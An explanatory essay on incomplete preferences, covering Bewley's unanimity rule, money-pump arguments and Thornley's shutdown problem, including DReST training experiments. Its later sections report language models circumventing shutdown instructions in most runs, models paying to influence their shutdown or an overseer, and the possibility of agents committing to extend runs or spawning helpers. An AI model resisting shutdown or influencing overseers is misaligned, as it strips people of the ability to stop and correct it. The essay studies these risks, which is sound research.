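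### Acting only when every weighting agrees

Under the *unanimity rule*, an agent that holds one option switches to another only if every permissible weighting ranks the new option higher. An agent holding A accepts A+ but refuses B, because B scores lower than A at a weight of 0.6. An agent holding B refuses both A and A+, because both score lower than B at a weight of 0.4.

| Agent holds | Offer of A | Offer of A+ | Offer of B | Offer of C |
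|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| A+ | refuses | – | refuses | refuses |
| B | refuses | refuses | – | refuses |
| C | accepts | accepts | refuses | – |

Two agents with identical preferences can therefore end up with A+ and B respectively, and neither will want to swap.

The economist Truman Bewley developed this way of acting in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), a paper he first circulated in 1986. He starts from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. His decision maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher on all of them. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the name "unanimity rule" by treating each distribution as the opinion of one expert, so that all the experts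 have to agree. Bewley adds an *inertia assumption*, that a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it.

Applying this to weights is an analogy, because not knowing the odds is different from having no correct trade-off. But the arithmetic is the same. The table would not change if A's scores of 8 and 3 were payoffs in two possible states of the world and the probability of the first state were between 0.4 and 0.6.

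Bewley wanted to explain ordinary economic behaviour. In the standard theory, two people who disagree about the probability of an event should be willing to bet on it, yet people seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. With inertia, they bet only if one person's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. He thought inertia might also explain why some kinds of insurance don't exist and why wages are slow to change, though he called this speculation.

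He says inertia does not follow from rationality, since choosing a plan that is incomparable with the starting position would be just as rational. So an agent with incomplete preferences stalls because somebody added a rule that favours the current option, not because of the preferences alone. A designer could instead tell an agent with the same preferences to pick any option that no other option beats at every weight. But inertia, unlike careless picking, stops an agent from making a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it started with.

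It also has drawbacks, especially for an agent that plans badly. In one of Bewley's examples, a person borrows money against a future income of either 3 or 5, and believes that the probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. He ignores the possibility of being offered insurance and borrows 2. He is then offered insurance that would pay him 2 if his income is low and take 1 from him if it is high. This is worth buying if the probability of a low income is 1/3 but not if it is 1/6, so he refuses. Had he thought about insurance beforehand, he could have planned to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it was offered. That plan is better than his actual one at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was.

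Stricter forms of inertia make an agent stall more often. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) considers a decision maker who can only approximate complicated options, and who compares an upper estimate of the default with a lower estimate of the alternative. An agent that applied this comparison to its weights would not even swap A for A+, because A+ might score as little as 5.2 and A as much as 6.0. The agent would overlook that A+ scores higher than A at every weight.

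### What counts as the current option

The unanimity rule needs a starting point, and Bewley found it hard to define one. He offers three versions:

- *Surprises.* The starting point is whatever the person was planning to do, and inertia applies only to alternatives that she did not foresee. Once she switches, the new plan becomes the starting point.
- *Foreseen opportunities.* The person expects new opportunities and compares using each one with not using it. Bewley proves that a plan of this kind can also be undominated, provided the opportunities are independent of each other.
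- *Rough plans.* Nobody can plan for every contingency, so people follow approximate plans and abandon them only when they see an improvement. Bewley adds that more powerful computers would not remove this limit, because what people lack is imagination.

The same agent can act differently under these versions. Suppose an agent has planned to carry out A but is idle. If the plan is the starting point, the agent goes ahead, but if idleness is the starting point, it does A only if every permissible weighting favours A over doing nothing.

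Doing nothing is also an option, and it often scores very well on one objective and poorly on another. A car that stops behind a cyclist, for example, makes no progress but keeps its distance. If doing nothing scores (2, 9), its weighted total is 6.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 4.8 at 0.6, which makes it incomparable with A, A+, B and C. An agent that starts idle will refuse all four, and an agent that starts with any of them will refuse to stop. This inertia is different from caution, since a car that is already overtaking would carry on for the same reason that a stationary car would wait.

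If idleness scored only (4, 4), all four options would be better at every permissible weight. An agent would take whichever of A and B it was offered first and then refuse the other. If it were offered both at once, the rule would allow either move without determining which, so even an agent with inertia sometimes has to pick.

The value of doing nothing can also change over time. Suppose A and B remain available, but waiting lowers the idle option's second score from 9 to 7.5. B now beats idling throughout the range of weights (5.8 against 5.3 at one end, 5.2 against 4.2 at the other), while A still loses to it at a weight of 0.4. The agent will move to B, though it has no more reason than before to think B better than A. If a designer treats waiting as a neutral default, the agent's choice may depend on which objective deteriorates fastest.

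Agents that pick, such as a driving planner that minimises a weighted sum, avoid these problems. Wang accepts that people sometimes need such agents. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and create serious hazards, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and military uses. He is mainly concerned with less frequent decisions that leave time for thought.

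### Whether incomparability would paralyse an agent

Some people reject incomparability altogether because it seems that, if incomparable options are common, an agent with incomplete preferences could never do anything. A reader raises this objection in a comment on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post in which McCay (2025) suggests that incommensurable values could be a serious obstacle to aligning AI systems. The commenter argues that every action has some probability of trading one value against another, so if the two values have no common measure, every action is a choice between incommensurable goods. A person who took this seriously, the commenter says, would be permanently paralysed.

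A conflict between objectives need not make the options incomparable. Suppose an action is certain to gain 1 point on the first objective and has a probability *p* of losing 5 points on the second. With weights of 0.4 on the first objective and 0.6 on the second, the expected gain is 0.4 and the expected loss is 3*p*, so acting is better if *p* is below about 13 per cent. With the weights swapped, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 2*p*, so acting is better if *p* is below 30 per cent. The agent should clearly act when the risk is under 13 per cent and clearly refrain when it is over 30 per cent, so only the cases in between are hard.

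The objection would work if the permissible weights on the first objective went down to zero, since then even a tiny risk to the second would leave the action incomparable with doing nothing. But this is an extreme view about the two values. People can deny that the values have an exact exchange rate and still think a one-in-a-billion risk of a small loss is worth taking for a large gain.

The objection also depends on the assumption that an agent may act only when it prefers acting to doing nothing. Bewley's theory does not require this of a rational agent. The same reasoning would count equally against doing nothing, since that is also one of the incomparable options and the agent does not prefer it either.

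The commenter's second argument starts from uncertainty about whether the two values are incommensurable. On this argument, a person should have some credence that they are commensurable, and she should decide as though they were, because if they are incommensurable she has no reason to act either way. But somebody choosing between A and B has reasons on both sides, just no overall verdict. A slight chance that B is better need not settle the matter, just as the extra half point in A+ is a real advantage over A but does not settle the choice between A+ and B. The argument also leaves open which weight she should assume. If she gives equal credence to every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, her best estimate is 0.5, and A and B tie.

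So incomparability can nearly paralyse an agent that combines a wide range of weights with a strict unanimity rule, but it does not paralyse agents in general. Bewley expected to find something like this in real life, and suggested that incomplete preferences could make very simple behaviour rational, such as retailers setting prices by a fixed mark-up.

### The blockage problem

An agent that picks by a weighted sum never stalls, but somebody has to choose its weights. Many alignment methods need a single set of weights on human values for the agent to optimise, but Wang argues that often no precise set is correct. This is his *blockage problem*. For example, it would be wrong to insist that efficiency and fairness count for exactly 50 per cent each. More careful moral reasoning would not supply a better number, because no precise number is correct.

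Wang allows a few exceptions. Pure utilitarianism supposedly avoids the problem by measuring everything as welfare, and so does John Rawls's theory of justice, which ranks its principles in strict order of priority. Changing the target of alignment does not help much. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have proposed aligning AI systems with the norms of a social role instead of with people's preferences, but Wang replies that these norms can also conflict, with no fixed rate for trading one off against another.

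Wang notes that older computer programs also made choices with weights that nobody could show to be correct, and people have mostly been content with them. He thinks the problem matters more now because AI agents are often more general and less directly supervised.

It is easy to mistake the blockage problem for moral uncertainty or moral disagreement, which alignment researchers have discussed much more. Wang separates them by imagining a group of ethics experts who agree completely, with full certainty, about which values matter and how to combine them. One of the things they agree on is that several sets of weights are permissible and none is uniquely correct. Compare three panels that a designer might consult about the numerical example:

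| What the panel believes | What could settle the weight |
|---|---|
| One weight is correct, and it is probably somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | More evidence or reflection, or a best estimate in the meantime |
| Half are certain that it is 0.4 and half that it is 0.6 | Persuasion, a vote or a compromise |
| All are certain that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible and none is correct | Nothing further to discover or to agree on |

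All three panels give the designer the same numbers, but only the third has Wang's problem. An agent that uses 0.45 will treat B as better than A, and the third panel is certain that B is not better.

The example shows that the problem is distinct, but not how common it is. It also assumes that the experts are unusually sure, and agree, about which weights are permissible. Real experts who accepted the range might still argue about whether 0.38 falls inside it, so a designer would probably face some uncertainty and disagreement as well. The third panel can also give the designer the whole range, which is enough for a method that accepts a range of weights, as the robotics planners with incomplete preferences in effect do. The problem affects only methods that require a single correct set of weights.

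### How the liver study left the weights open

The liver-transplant simulations show how much a designer can do before reaching this point. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, ran them on records from 2010 and 2011 and averaged 20 runs for each policy. Some of the policies subtract a distance penalty from medical urgency, and λ sets the penalty per nautical mile. When λ is zero, livers go to the sickest candidates anywhere in the country. A candidate with an urgency of 35 who is 500 miles away scores the same as one with an urgency of 30 who is 100 miles away when λ is 0.0125, which makes one point of urgency worth 80 miles. The nearer candidate gets the liver only if λ is larger than that.

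The study also compared two measures of urgency. In simulations of the distribution policy then in force, using OPOM, a machine-learning score that predicts whether a candidate will die or leave the waiting list within three months, led to an average of 418 fewer deaths a year than using the standard score, MELD. Data can show which score predicts deaths better and how deaths, travel and regional inequality change with λ, but not how much extra travel a given reduction in inequality is worth. The study therefore left the choice of policy to policymakers.

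Policymakers have since made choices of this kind. In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American allocation system, began moving the allocation of every organ to a composite score. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how researchers helped OPTN explore the efficient policies for lungs, and the resulting lung policy has been in force since 9 March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* defines weights as the relative importance of each attribute and describes an exercise in which participants rate the attributes against one another. Such an exercise can produce usable weights whether participants think they are estimating a correct value or choosing an acceptable one.

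The lung policy suggests that institutions can act without first proving that their weights are correct. The liver policy is a less useful test because a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration, directed the OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution (OPTN, 2025). That order is not evidence that the liver committee was unable to settle on weights.

### Three ways to act without correct weights

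Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that methods which keep several objectives apart only postpone the problem. An agent can represent a whole set of Pareto-optimal policies, but at the moment of action it has to select one. Spizzirri sees three ways to do this and thinks that all of them fail:

- *Implicit weighting.* The agent trades the values off after all, at a rate that nobody has justified.
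- *Arbitrary tie-breaking.* The agent picks at random or by some irrelevant feature, and so gives up the claim that its choice reflects human values.
- *Deference to people.* The agent asks a human each time. This does not scale, and it produces more records of what people chose, which do not by themselves show what they ought to choose.

The list is useful, but each objection is weaker than it looks. A weighting need not be hidden, since a transplant authority can publish and explain its λ. Arbitrary tie-breaking is a real danger after an ordinary Pareto filter, because the filter keeps C and the tie-break could select it. But if the filter uses the permissible weights, a random choice among the remaining options does not go against the principal's values.

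When an agent defers to people, they can decide on a rule instead of on each case. For example, the adopted lung policy covers every deceased-donor lung in the country. The worry about records of human choices applies mainly when a designer treats those choices as evidence of the correct weights. A committee with the authority to set a policy is making a decision and need not claim to have discovered the correct weights.

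Spizzirri's best example is content moderation, where freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy can all conflict. Spizzirri rightly says that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states such a conflict without resolving it. The further claim that every weighting sacrifices something important is not enough to support the conclusion. Choosing A over C also sacrifices something, yet the principal has no doubt about that choice. Spizzirri limits the conclusion to specifications that nobody revises, and accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a narrow tool under outside supervision.

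### Whether any permissible weighting is good enough

Even if no weights are correct, a designer might argue that she can pick any permissible weight, such as 0.45 or 0.5, because none of them is incorrect. The agent will then never choose an option over one that the principal prefers. Because it follows a single consistent ranking, it also cannot make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, this seems sufficient.

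This reply removes much of the blockage problem, because a designer can build an acceptable agent without knowing the correct weights, provided she knows which weights are permissible. That may be hard to find out. A weight of 0.7 looks much like 0.6, but it makes the agent choose C over A (6.6 against 6.5), which the principal rejects. Aiming for the middle of the permissible range reduces the risk of such mistakes, but the designer still needs to know roughly where that range is.

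Decisions that are each permissible might still seem unfair when they are repeated. Suppose any rate from 60 to 100 miles per point of urgency is permissible for livers, so that either of the two candidates above could receive the organ. If the authority fixes the rate at 70 miles, the nearer candidate wins every time this pair of scores comes up, and people who live far from donor hospitals lose every time. The designer can address this by comparing whole policies and counting regional inequality as one of the objectives, as Bertsimas and colleagues did. This may rule out some policies, but several will probably remain incomparable.

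The reply also doesn't address who should choose the weight. Wang suggests that people may want to reserve some value trade-offs for humans even if AI agents become able to make them. A wide permissible range gives whoever sets the weight a lot of power, particularly when the weight determines who gets a liver. Wang's experts would accept any weight in the range, but they could still reasonably object if an engineer chose one without telling anybody.

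## Sequences of choices: losses, consistency and shutdown

An agent that picks either option whenever it has no preference doesn't miss opportunities by stalling, but it can trade away something it already has for something worse. Suppose it holds A+, which scores (8.5, 3) on its two objectives, and a trader offers it B, which scores (4, 7). It has no preference between them, so it may swap. The trader then offers A, which scores (8, 3), in return for B. Again it has no preference, so it may swap. The agent now holds A, which is half a point worse than A+ on the first objective and no better on the second.

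The agent would never have exchanged A+ for A directly, because it prefers A+ to A at every permissible weight. It would now give up almost half a point on the first objective to get A+ back, and the trader could then start again. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*.

If only the first option gets worse, the pump eventually stops. Once that option's first score falls below about 6.7, the agent prefers B and keeps it. But a trader who lowers both options can go on indefinitely. Starting from A at (8, 3), the agent may swap to (3.5, 6.5), then to (7, 2), then to (2.5, 5.5) and then to (6, 1). It has no preference at any of these steps, yet after four swaps it is two points worse off on both objectives.

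An agent avoids this loss if its weight stays fixed. With a weight of 0.45, it swaps A+ for B and then refuses A. With a weight of 0.5, it keeps A+. But if engineers change the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 between the two offers, the agent swaps A+ for B and then B for A. It ends up with A even though both weights are permissible.

Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson uses pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. The pump against incomplete preferences is weaker than the classic one against circular preferences. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea wants to make every trade in the circle, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences is merely free to make the losing trades. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends with A a quarter of the time.

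### Losing by refusing

The unanimity rule stops this pump, because an agent holding A+ refuses B. But an agent that applies the rule to one offer at a time can miss a gain. Suppose it holds A and knows that one trader will offer B for A and a second will then offer A+ for B. It refuses B and keeps A, although the two swaps would have given it A+.

Incomplete preferences are not really to blame for this loss. An agent that looked ahead would compare A with A+, the result of making both swaps, and every weight favours A+. A second case is harder to dismiss. Half the time the agent starts with A and receives a single offer, B. The other half of the time it starts with B and receives a single offer, A+. There is never a second trade to look ahead to, and the unanimity rule refuses both offers. Now compare the policies that the agent could adopt before it knows which situation it will face:

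| Policy | Ends with, half the time each | Expected score at *w* = 0.4 | Expected score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A or B | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Accept only B | B in both cases | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Accept only A+ | A or A+ | 5.1 | 6.15 |
| Accept both offers | B or A+ | 5.5 | 5.75 |

At every permissible weight, accepting both offers is better than refusing both, because the agent gets B equally often under either policy but gets A+ instead of A.

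Some AI safety researchers conclude from cases like this that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. They picture the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Here one member uses a weight of 0.4 and vetoes the swap from B to A+, while the other uses 0.6 and vetoes the swap from A to B. Both expect to gain if both give up their vetoes, so an agent that could bind itself to this in advance would have a reason to do so. It would then act as though it ranked A+ above B and B above A.

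The members need to adjust the contract when the two situations are not equally likely. If the agent starts with A three quarters of the time, accepting every offer makes it end with B too often, and the member with weight 0.6 loses (5.475 against 5.8). To fix this, the members can agree to accept B in a random third of the cases where the agent starts with A, and to accept A+ whenever it starts with B. The agent then ends with B exactly as often as it starts with B, and it gets A+ instead of A in a quarter of all cases. Such a contract exists whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both.

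Each of the three remaining policies in the table matches the behaviour of an agent with a fixed weight. Accepting only B fits any weight below about 0.47, accepting only A+ fits any weight above 0.5, and accepting both fits the weights in between. So the argument shows that an agent can have good reason to act as if its preferences were complete. It doesn't show that one complete ranking is correct, because the three policies are incomparable with each other and the agent still has to pick one.

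The argument also assumes that the agent can commit itself and knows roughly how often each offer will come. If the committee members expect different offers, there may be no contract that they would all sign. It is also odd for an agent to plan carefully when it signs the contract but consider only the current offer when it trades. This makes more sense if a designer or a training process chooses the policy and the agent merely carries it out, as with many AI agents.

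### Coherence arguments and a rule about refused options

This dispute matters in AI safety because people have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI agents will be expected-utility maximisers. The premises of this *coherence argument* are that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and that advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. People often add that these expected-utility maximisers will seek power and resist being switched off.

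Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects expected utility with a set of axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so much of the argument depends on the pump for completeness.

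Thornley thinks an agent can escape that pump by never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. In the example, an agent that swaps A+ for B has turned down A+. When the trader offers A, the agent refuses, because it prefers A+ to A. It ends with B, which is incomparable with A+.

The rule makes the agent's choices depend on how it came to hold B:

| How the agent came to hold B | Offer of A | Offer of A+ | Offer of C |
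|---|---|---|---|
| It started with B | may accept | may accept | may accept |
| It gave up A | may accept | may accept | refuses |
| It gave up A+ | refuses | may accept | refuses |

Following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Thornley's proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent gave up A+ and then could choose only A or C. The rule would forbid both, since the agent prefers A+ to each. But an agent that met the three conditions would have foreseen this and kept A+. So whenever the agent gives up an option, at least one later option must be no worse than anything it has given up, and the rule lets it choose that option.

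These conditions are demanding. An agent might swap A+ for B and then unexpectedly lose B, leaving only A and C, so that any choice breaks the rule. Thornley answers that such a loss comes from the agent's ignorance and doesn't show that its preferences are defective. This is a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences are irrational, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to deploy an agent in a market where nobody knows the next offer.

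The rule also depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so an agent that holds A and has turned nothing down may stay with A, even if it could reach A+ by way of B. To avoid this loss as well, the agent has to compare whole plans at the start, reject any plan that is worse than another, and keep to the one it picks. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes this approach as a choice rule over plans and proves that an agent following it can keep its incomplete preferences without pursuing dominated plans.

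### What the rule costs

The agent needs to remember the options it has turned down, except any that are worse than another option it turned down, because those add no new restriction. An agent that restarts without its records, or hands its task to another agent without passing them on, is vulnerable to the money pump again.

A second drawback is that an observer can't predict the agent's choice from its preferences and current options. Two agents with the same preferences may both hold B, and one may accept A while the other refuses it because it once held A+. The refusal is part of a policy that protects the second agent from losses, but to an outsider it can look like the sunk cost fallacy, since A+ may no longer be available and the agent doesn't consider A worse than B. An auditor would need the agent's full history to tell the difference.

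The agent may also drift towards behaving as if its preferences were complete. An agent that gives up A+ for B and then refuses A acts just like one with a fixed weight of 0.45. As its list of refused options grows, fewer options remain open to it. Petersen calls this narrowing *trammelling*. The agent doesn't necessarily lose all its freedom, since it may still swap B back for A+. But some safety researchers want to rely on an agent's preferences staying incomplete, and they need to know how far the narrowing goes.

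### Incomplete preferences as a safety measure

The *shutdown problem*, as Thornley formulates it, is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Thornley's theorem about why this may be difficult. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or press the button itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

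An agent with complete preferences will want either to delay its shutdown or to hasten it unless it is exactly indifferent between the two, and a small improvement to either option ends that indifference. For example, if one more successful task becomes possible before shutdown, the agent has a reason to interfere with its shutdown. Incomparable options remain incomparable after small improvements, so an agent that finds running for longer and shutting down sooner incomparable would still have no preference after the extra task became possible.

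Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A *trajectory* is the whole course of events up to shutdown. For example, an agent trained this way to collect coins would prefer two coins to one in a short run, and four coins to three in a long run. But it would have no preference between the short run with two coins and the long run with four, even if the four were raised to five.

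With some further conditions, such preferences imply what Thornley calls *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one length of run more likely and another less likely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that the preferences between runs of the same length are meant to make the agent useful, and the lack of preferences between runs of different lengths is meant to stop it from spending resources on resisting shutdown. The proposal is a safeguard in case training has given the agent the wrong goals.

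### A reward that teaches an agent to randomise

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes that all look the same to it. In episode *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

reward = *λ*^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

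Here *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same run length, *k* is the number of run lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

The second factor removes the advantage of longer runs, because two coins out of a possible two count as much as four out of four. The first factor penalises repetition. With two lengths and *λ* = 0.9, it is 1 in the first episode. If the agent chooses a long run first, the factor in the second episode is about 0.95 for another long run and about 1.05 for a short one. Over 32 episodes, an agent that collects every available coin earns a total of about 16 if it always chooses the long run, and about 33 on average if it chooses between the two lengths at random with equal probability.

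Since the episodes look the same, an agent that doesn't remember earlier ones cannot alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at random and then taking the best run of that length. DReST thus uses an ordinary numerical reward to produce choices that are insensitive to small improvements.

Two measures track whether training has worked. The *Neutrality* score is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths:

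Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The *Usefulness* score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (expected coins in a run of length *l*) ÷ (the most coins the agent could expect in a run of length *l*).

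An agent that always takes the long run and collects every coin scores 1 for Usefulness and 0 for Neutrality.

This research defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. An indifferent agent could also choose at random, so a random choice alone does not show that two options are incomparable. It is stronger evidence if the agent keeps choosing at random when one of the lengths offers more coins.

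### The experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested DReST only on simple agents in small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models, and asked whether the behaviour carries over to situations that the agents did not meet in training. The results below come from the paper's June version, which has more tests than the first.

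In the grid experiments, an agent moves up, down, left or right and collects coins until it is shut down after a set number of steps. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent has two steps by default and a third if it presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 4 if it does. To score 1 on both measures, it has to press the button half the time and always take the best coin it can reach in each case.

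Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and averaged the results over five runs. On new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) for Neutrality and 0.74 for Usefulness with both algorithms. Agents trained with a conventional reward scored close to 0 for Neutrality, as expected. Surprisingly, the DReST agents were 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than the conventional ones on the new grids. The conventional agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising prevents overfitting, as other kinds of noise in training do.

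The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were fine-tuned on 2,048 prompts covering 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered four options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. The test used 500 prompts about other kinds of task and measured the probability that each model gave to each option.

A further 500 prompts tested neutrality in Thornley's sense, which the training had not directly targeted. In these, the model could interfere to make a longer run more likely. Interfering raised the expected score overall but lowered it for each length of run. For example, suppose that without interference the run is short half the time and scores 10, and long half the time and scores 30, for an average of 20. Interfering lowers the scores to 9 and 28 but makes the long run 90 per cent likely, which raises the average to 26.1. A model that maximises its expected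 score will interfere, but a neutral model won't, because interfering lowers the score for both lengths of run.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
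| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The first three rows show that the models learned the trained behaviour almost perfectly and applied it to new kinds of task. The last two rows matter more for safety but are harder to interpret. A neutral agent should never give something up to influence shutdown. If the models choose options in proportion to their probabilities, Qwen still does this about 30 per cent of the time and Llama about 23 per cent. If they always take the most likely option, they almost never do it, but they also stop randomising between short and long runs, as they were trained to do. A developer would need a way to make one model randomise between run lengths without giving anything up to influence shutdown.

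A general shift towards randomness can't fully explain the fall in the fourth row, because it would have moved Llama up from 0.418 towards 0.5, and Llama fell to 0.227. Three control tests of 200 prompts each support the same conclusion for Qwen. It favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score for each length of run, was close to indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered them. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this raised those scores or left them unchanged, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid such options in general.

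In an earlier experiment with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the prompts stated that the model could influence a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. All these tests use multiple-choice questions or small grids, and Cullen and colleagues plan to move on to agents that use computers and websites. They have not yet tested a central assumption of the proposal, that this pattern of preferences is easier to instil reliably than good goals. They think it should be, because a developer can easily observe the length of a run and reward it accurately.

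### What indifference to length would cost

Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to somebody who reasons that he will either be jailed for not paying his taxes or he won't, that in both cases he is better off not having paid, and that he therefore shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, an agent that only does its best for each length of run ignores that it could achieve more by running longer.

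In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A conventional agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however much the longer run is worth. Both can have perfect Usefulness scores. Thorstad notes that adding coins to the longer run can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large.

The number of coins an agent can lose has no limit, but the proportion does. If the agent chooses between two run lengths with equal probability, it gets the better run half the time, so on average it collects at least half of the best possible total. If the short run is worth 2 coins and the long run 100, it averages 51. With ten possible lengths, it might get little more than a tenth of the best total. An agent on a long project could stop at many different points, so the loss might be severe if it chose among them this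 way.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but have not yet tested it. The loss is large when the agent can freely extend its run, as in the grids. It should be much smaller when people decide how long the agent runs and the agent would have to give something up to change the length, because neutrality then only requires it not to make that trade.

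Thorstad also questions whether anyone needs to accept this loss. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A request would give the agent new information, since people's concern suggests that carrying on may be dangerous. An agent that cares about human preferences would also distinguish ignoring the button from defying a request. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks the claim that they would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe is much stronger.

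Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of shutdown resistance limited. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

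This is a fair reading of one experiment on models from 2025, in which resisting shutdown did no harm. But his reply to the theorem assumes that agents care at least somewhat about what people want, whereas Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that may not. Whether the loss in performance is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely training is to produce agents that don't care, and neither the theorem nor these experiments can establish that likelihood.

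The earlier argument about contracts raises a different problem for the proposal. Suppose that A and A+ are short runs, A+ is the better of the two, and B is a long run. Half the time the agent faces A and could extend it to B, and half the time it faces B and could stop early with A+. Making both changes keeps the share of long runs the same and improves the short ones. An agent with preferences only between runs of the same length therefore seems to have a reason to commit to both changes in advance. It would then extend its run whenever the short one was going badly, which may be exactly when people want to stop it. Cullen and colleagues did not test whether trained agents make such commitments.

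The proposal also doesn't guarantee anything about agents that create other agents. One reply in the discussion published with the June version concedes that a neutral agent would create helpers if this improved its results for each length of run. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice.

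### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also defend incomplete preferences, but for learning what people want. For shutdown, they instead rank obeying an instruction to shut down above every other objective.

One analysis starts with an agent that adds a bonus for obeying to its task score. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, so that the agent gets it for shutting down when told to shut down and for continuing when told to continue. If the training data omit the person's instruction, the agent will learn to favour whichever action is more common in the data, and will then either resist shutdown or cause it.

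Even with the right data, a fixed bonus may be too small. Suppose the bonus is 10 points and each completed task is worth 4. The agent will obey an instruction that makes it give up two tasks (8 points), but not one that makes it give up three (12 points). No finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell a good result on its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 4 is no larger than infinity plus 2.

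Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by keeping the two scores separate and comparing them in order:

| Instruction | Agent continues | Agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | (1, task score) | (0, task score) |
| Shut down | (0, task score) | (1, task score) |

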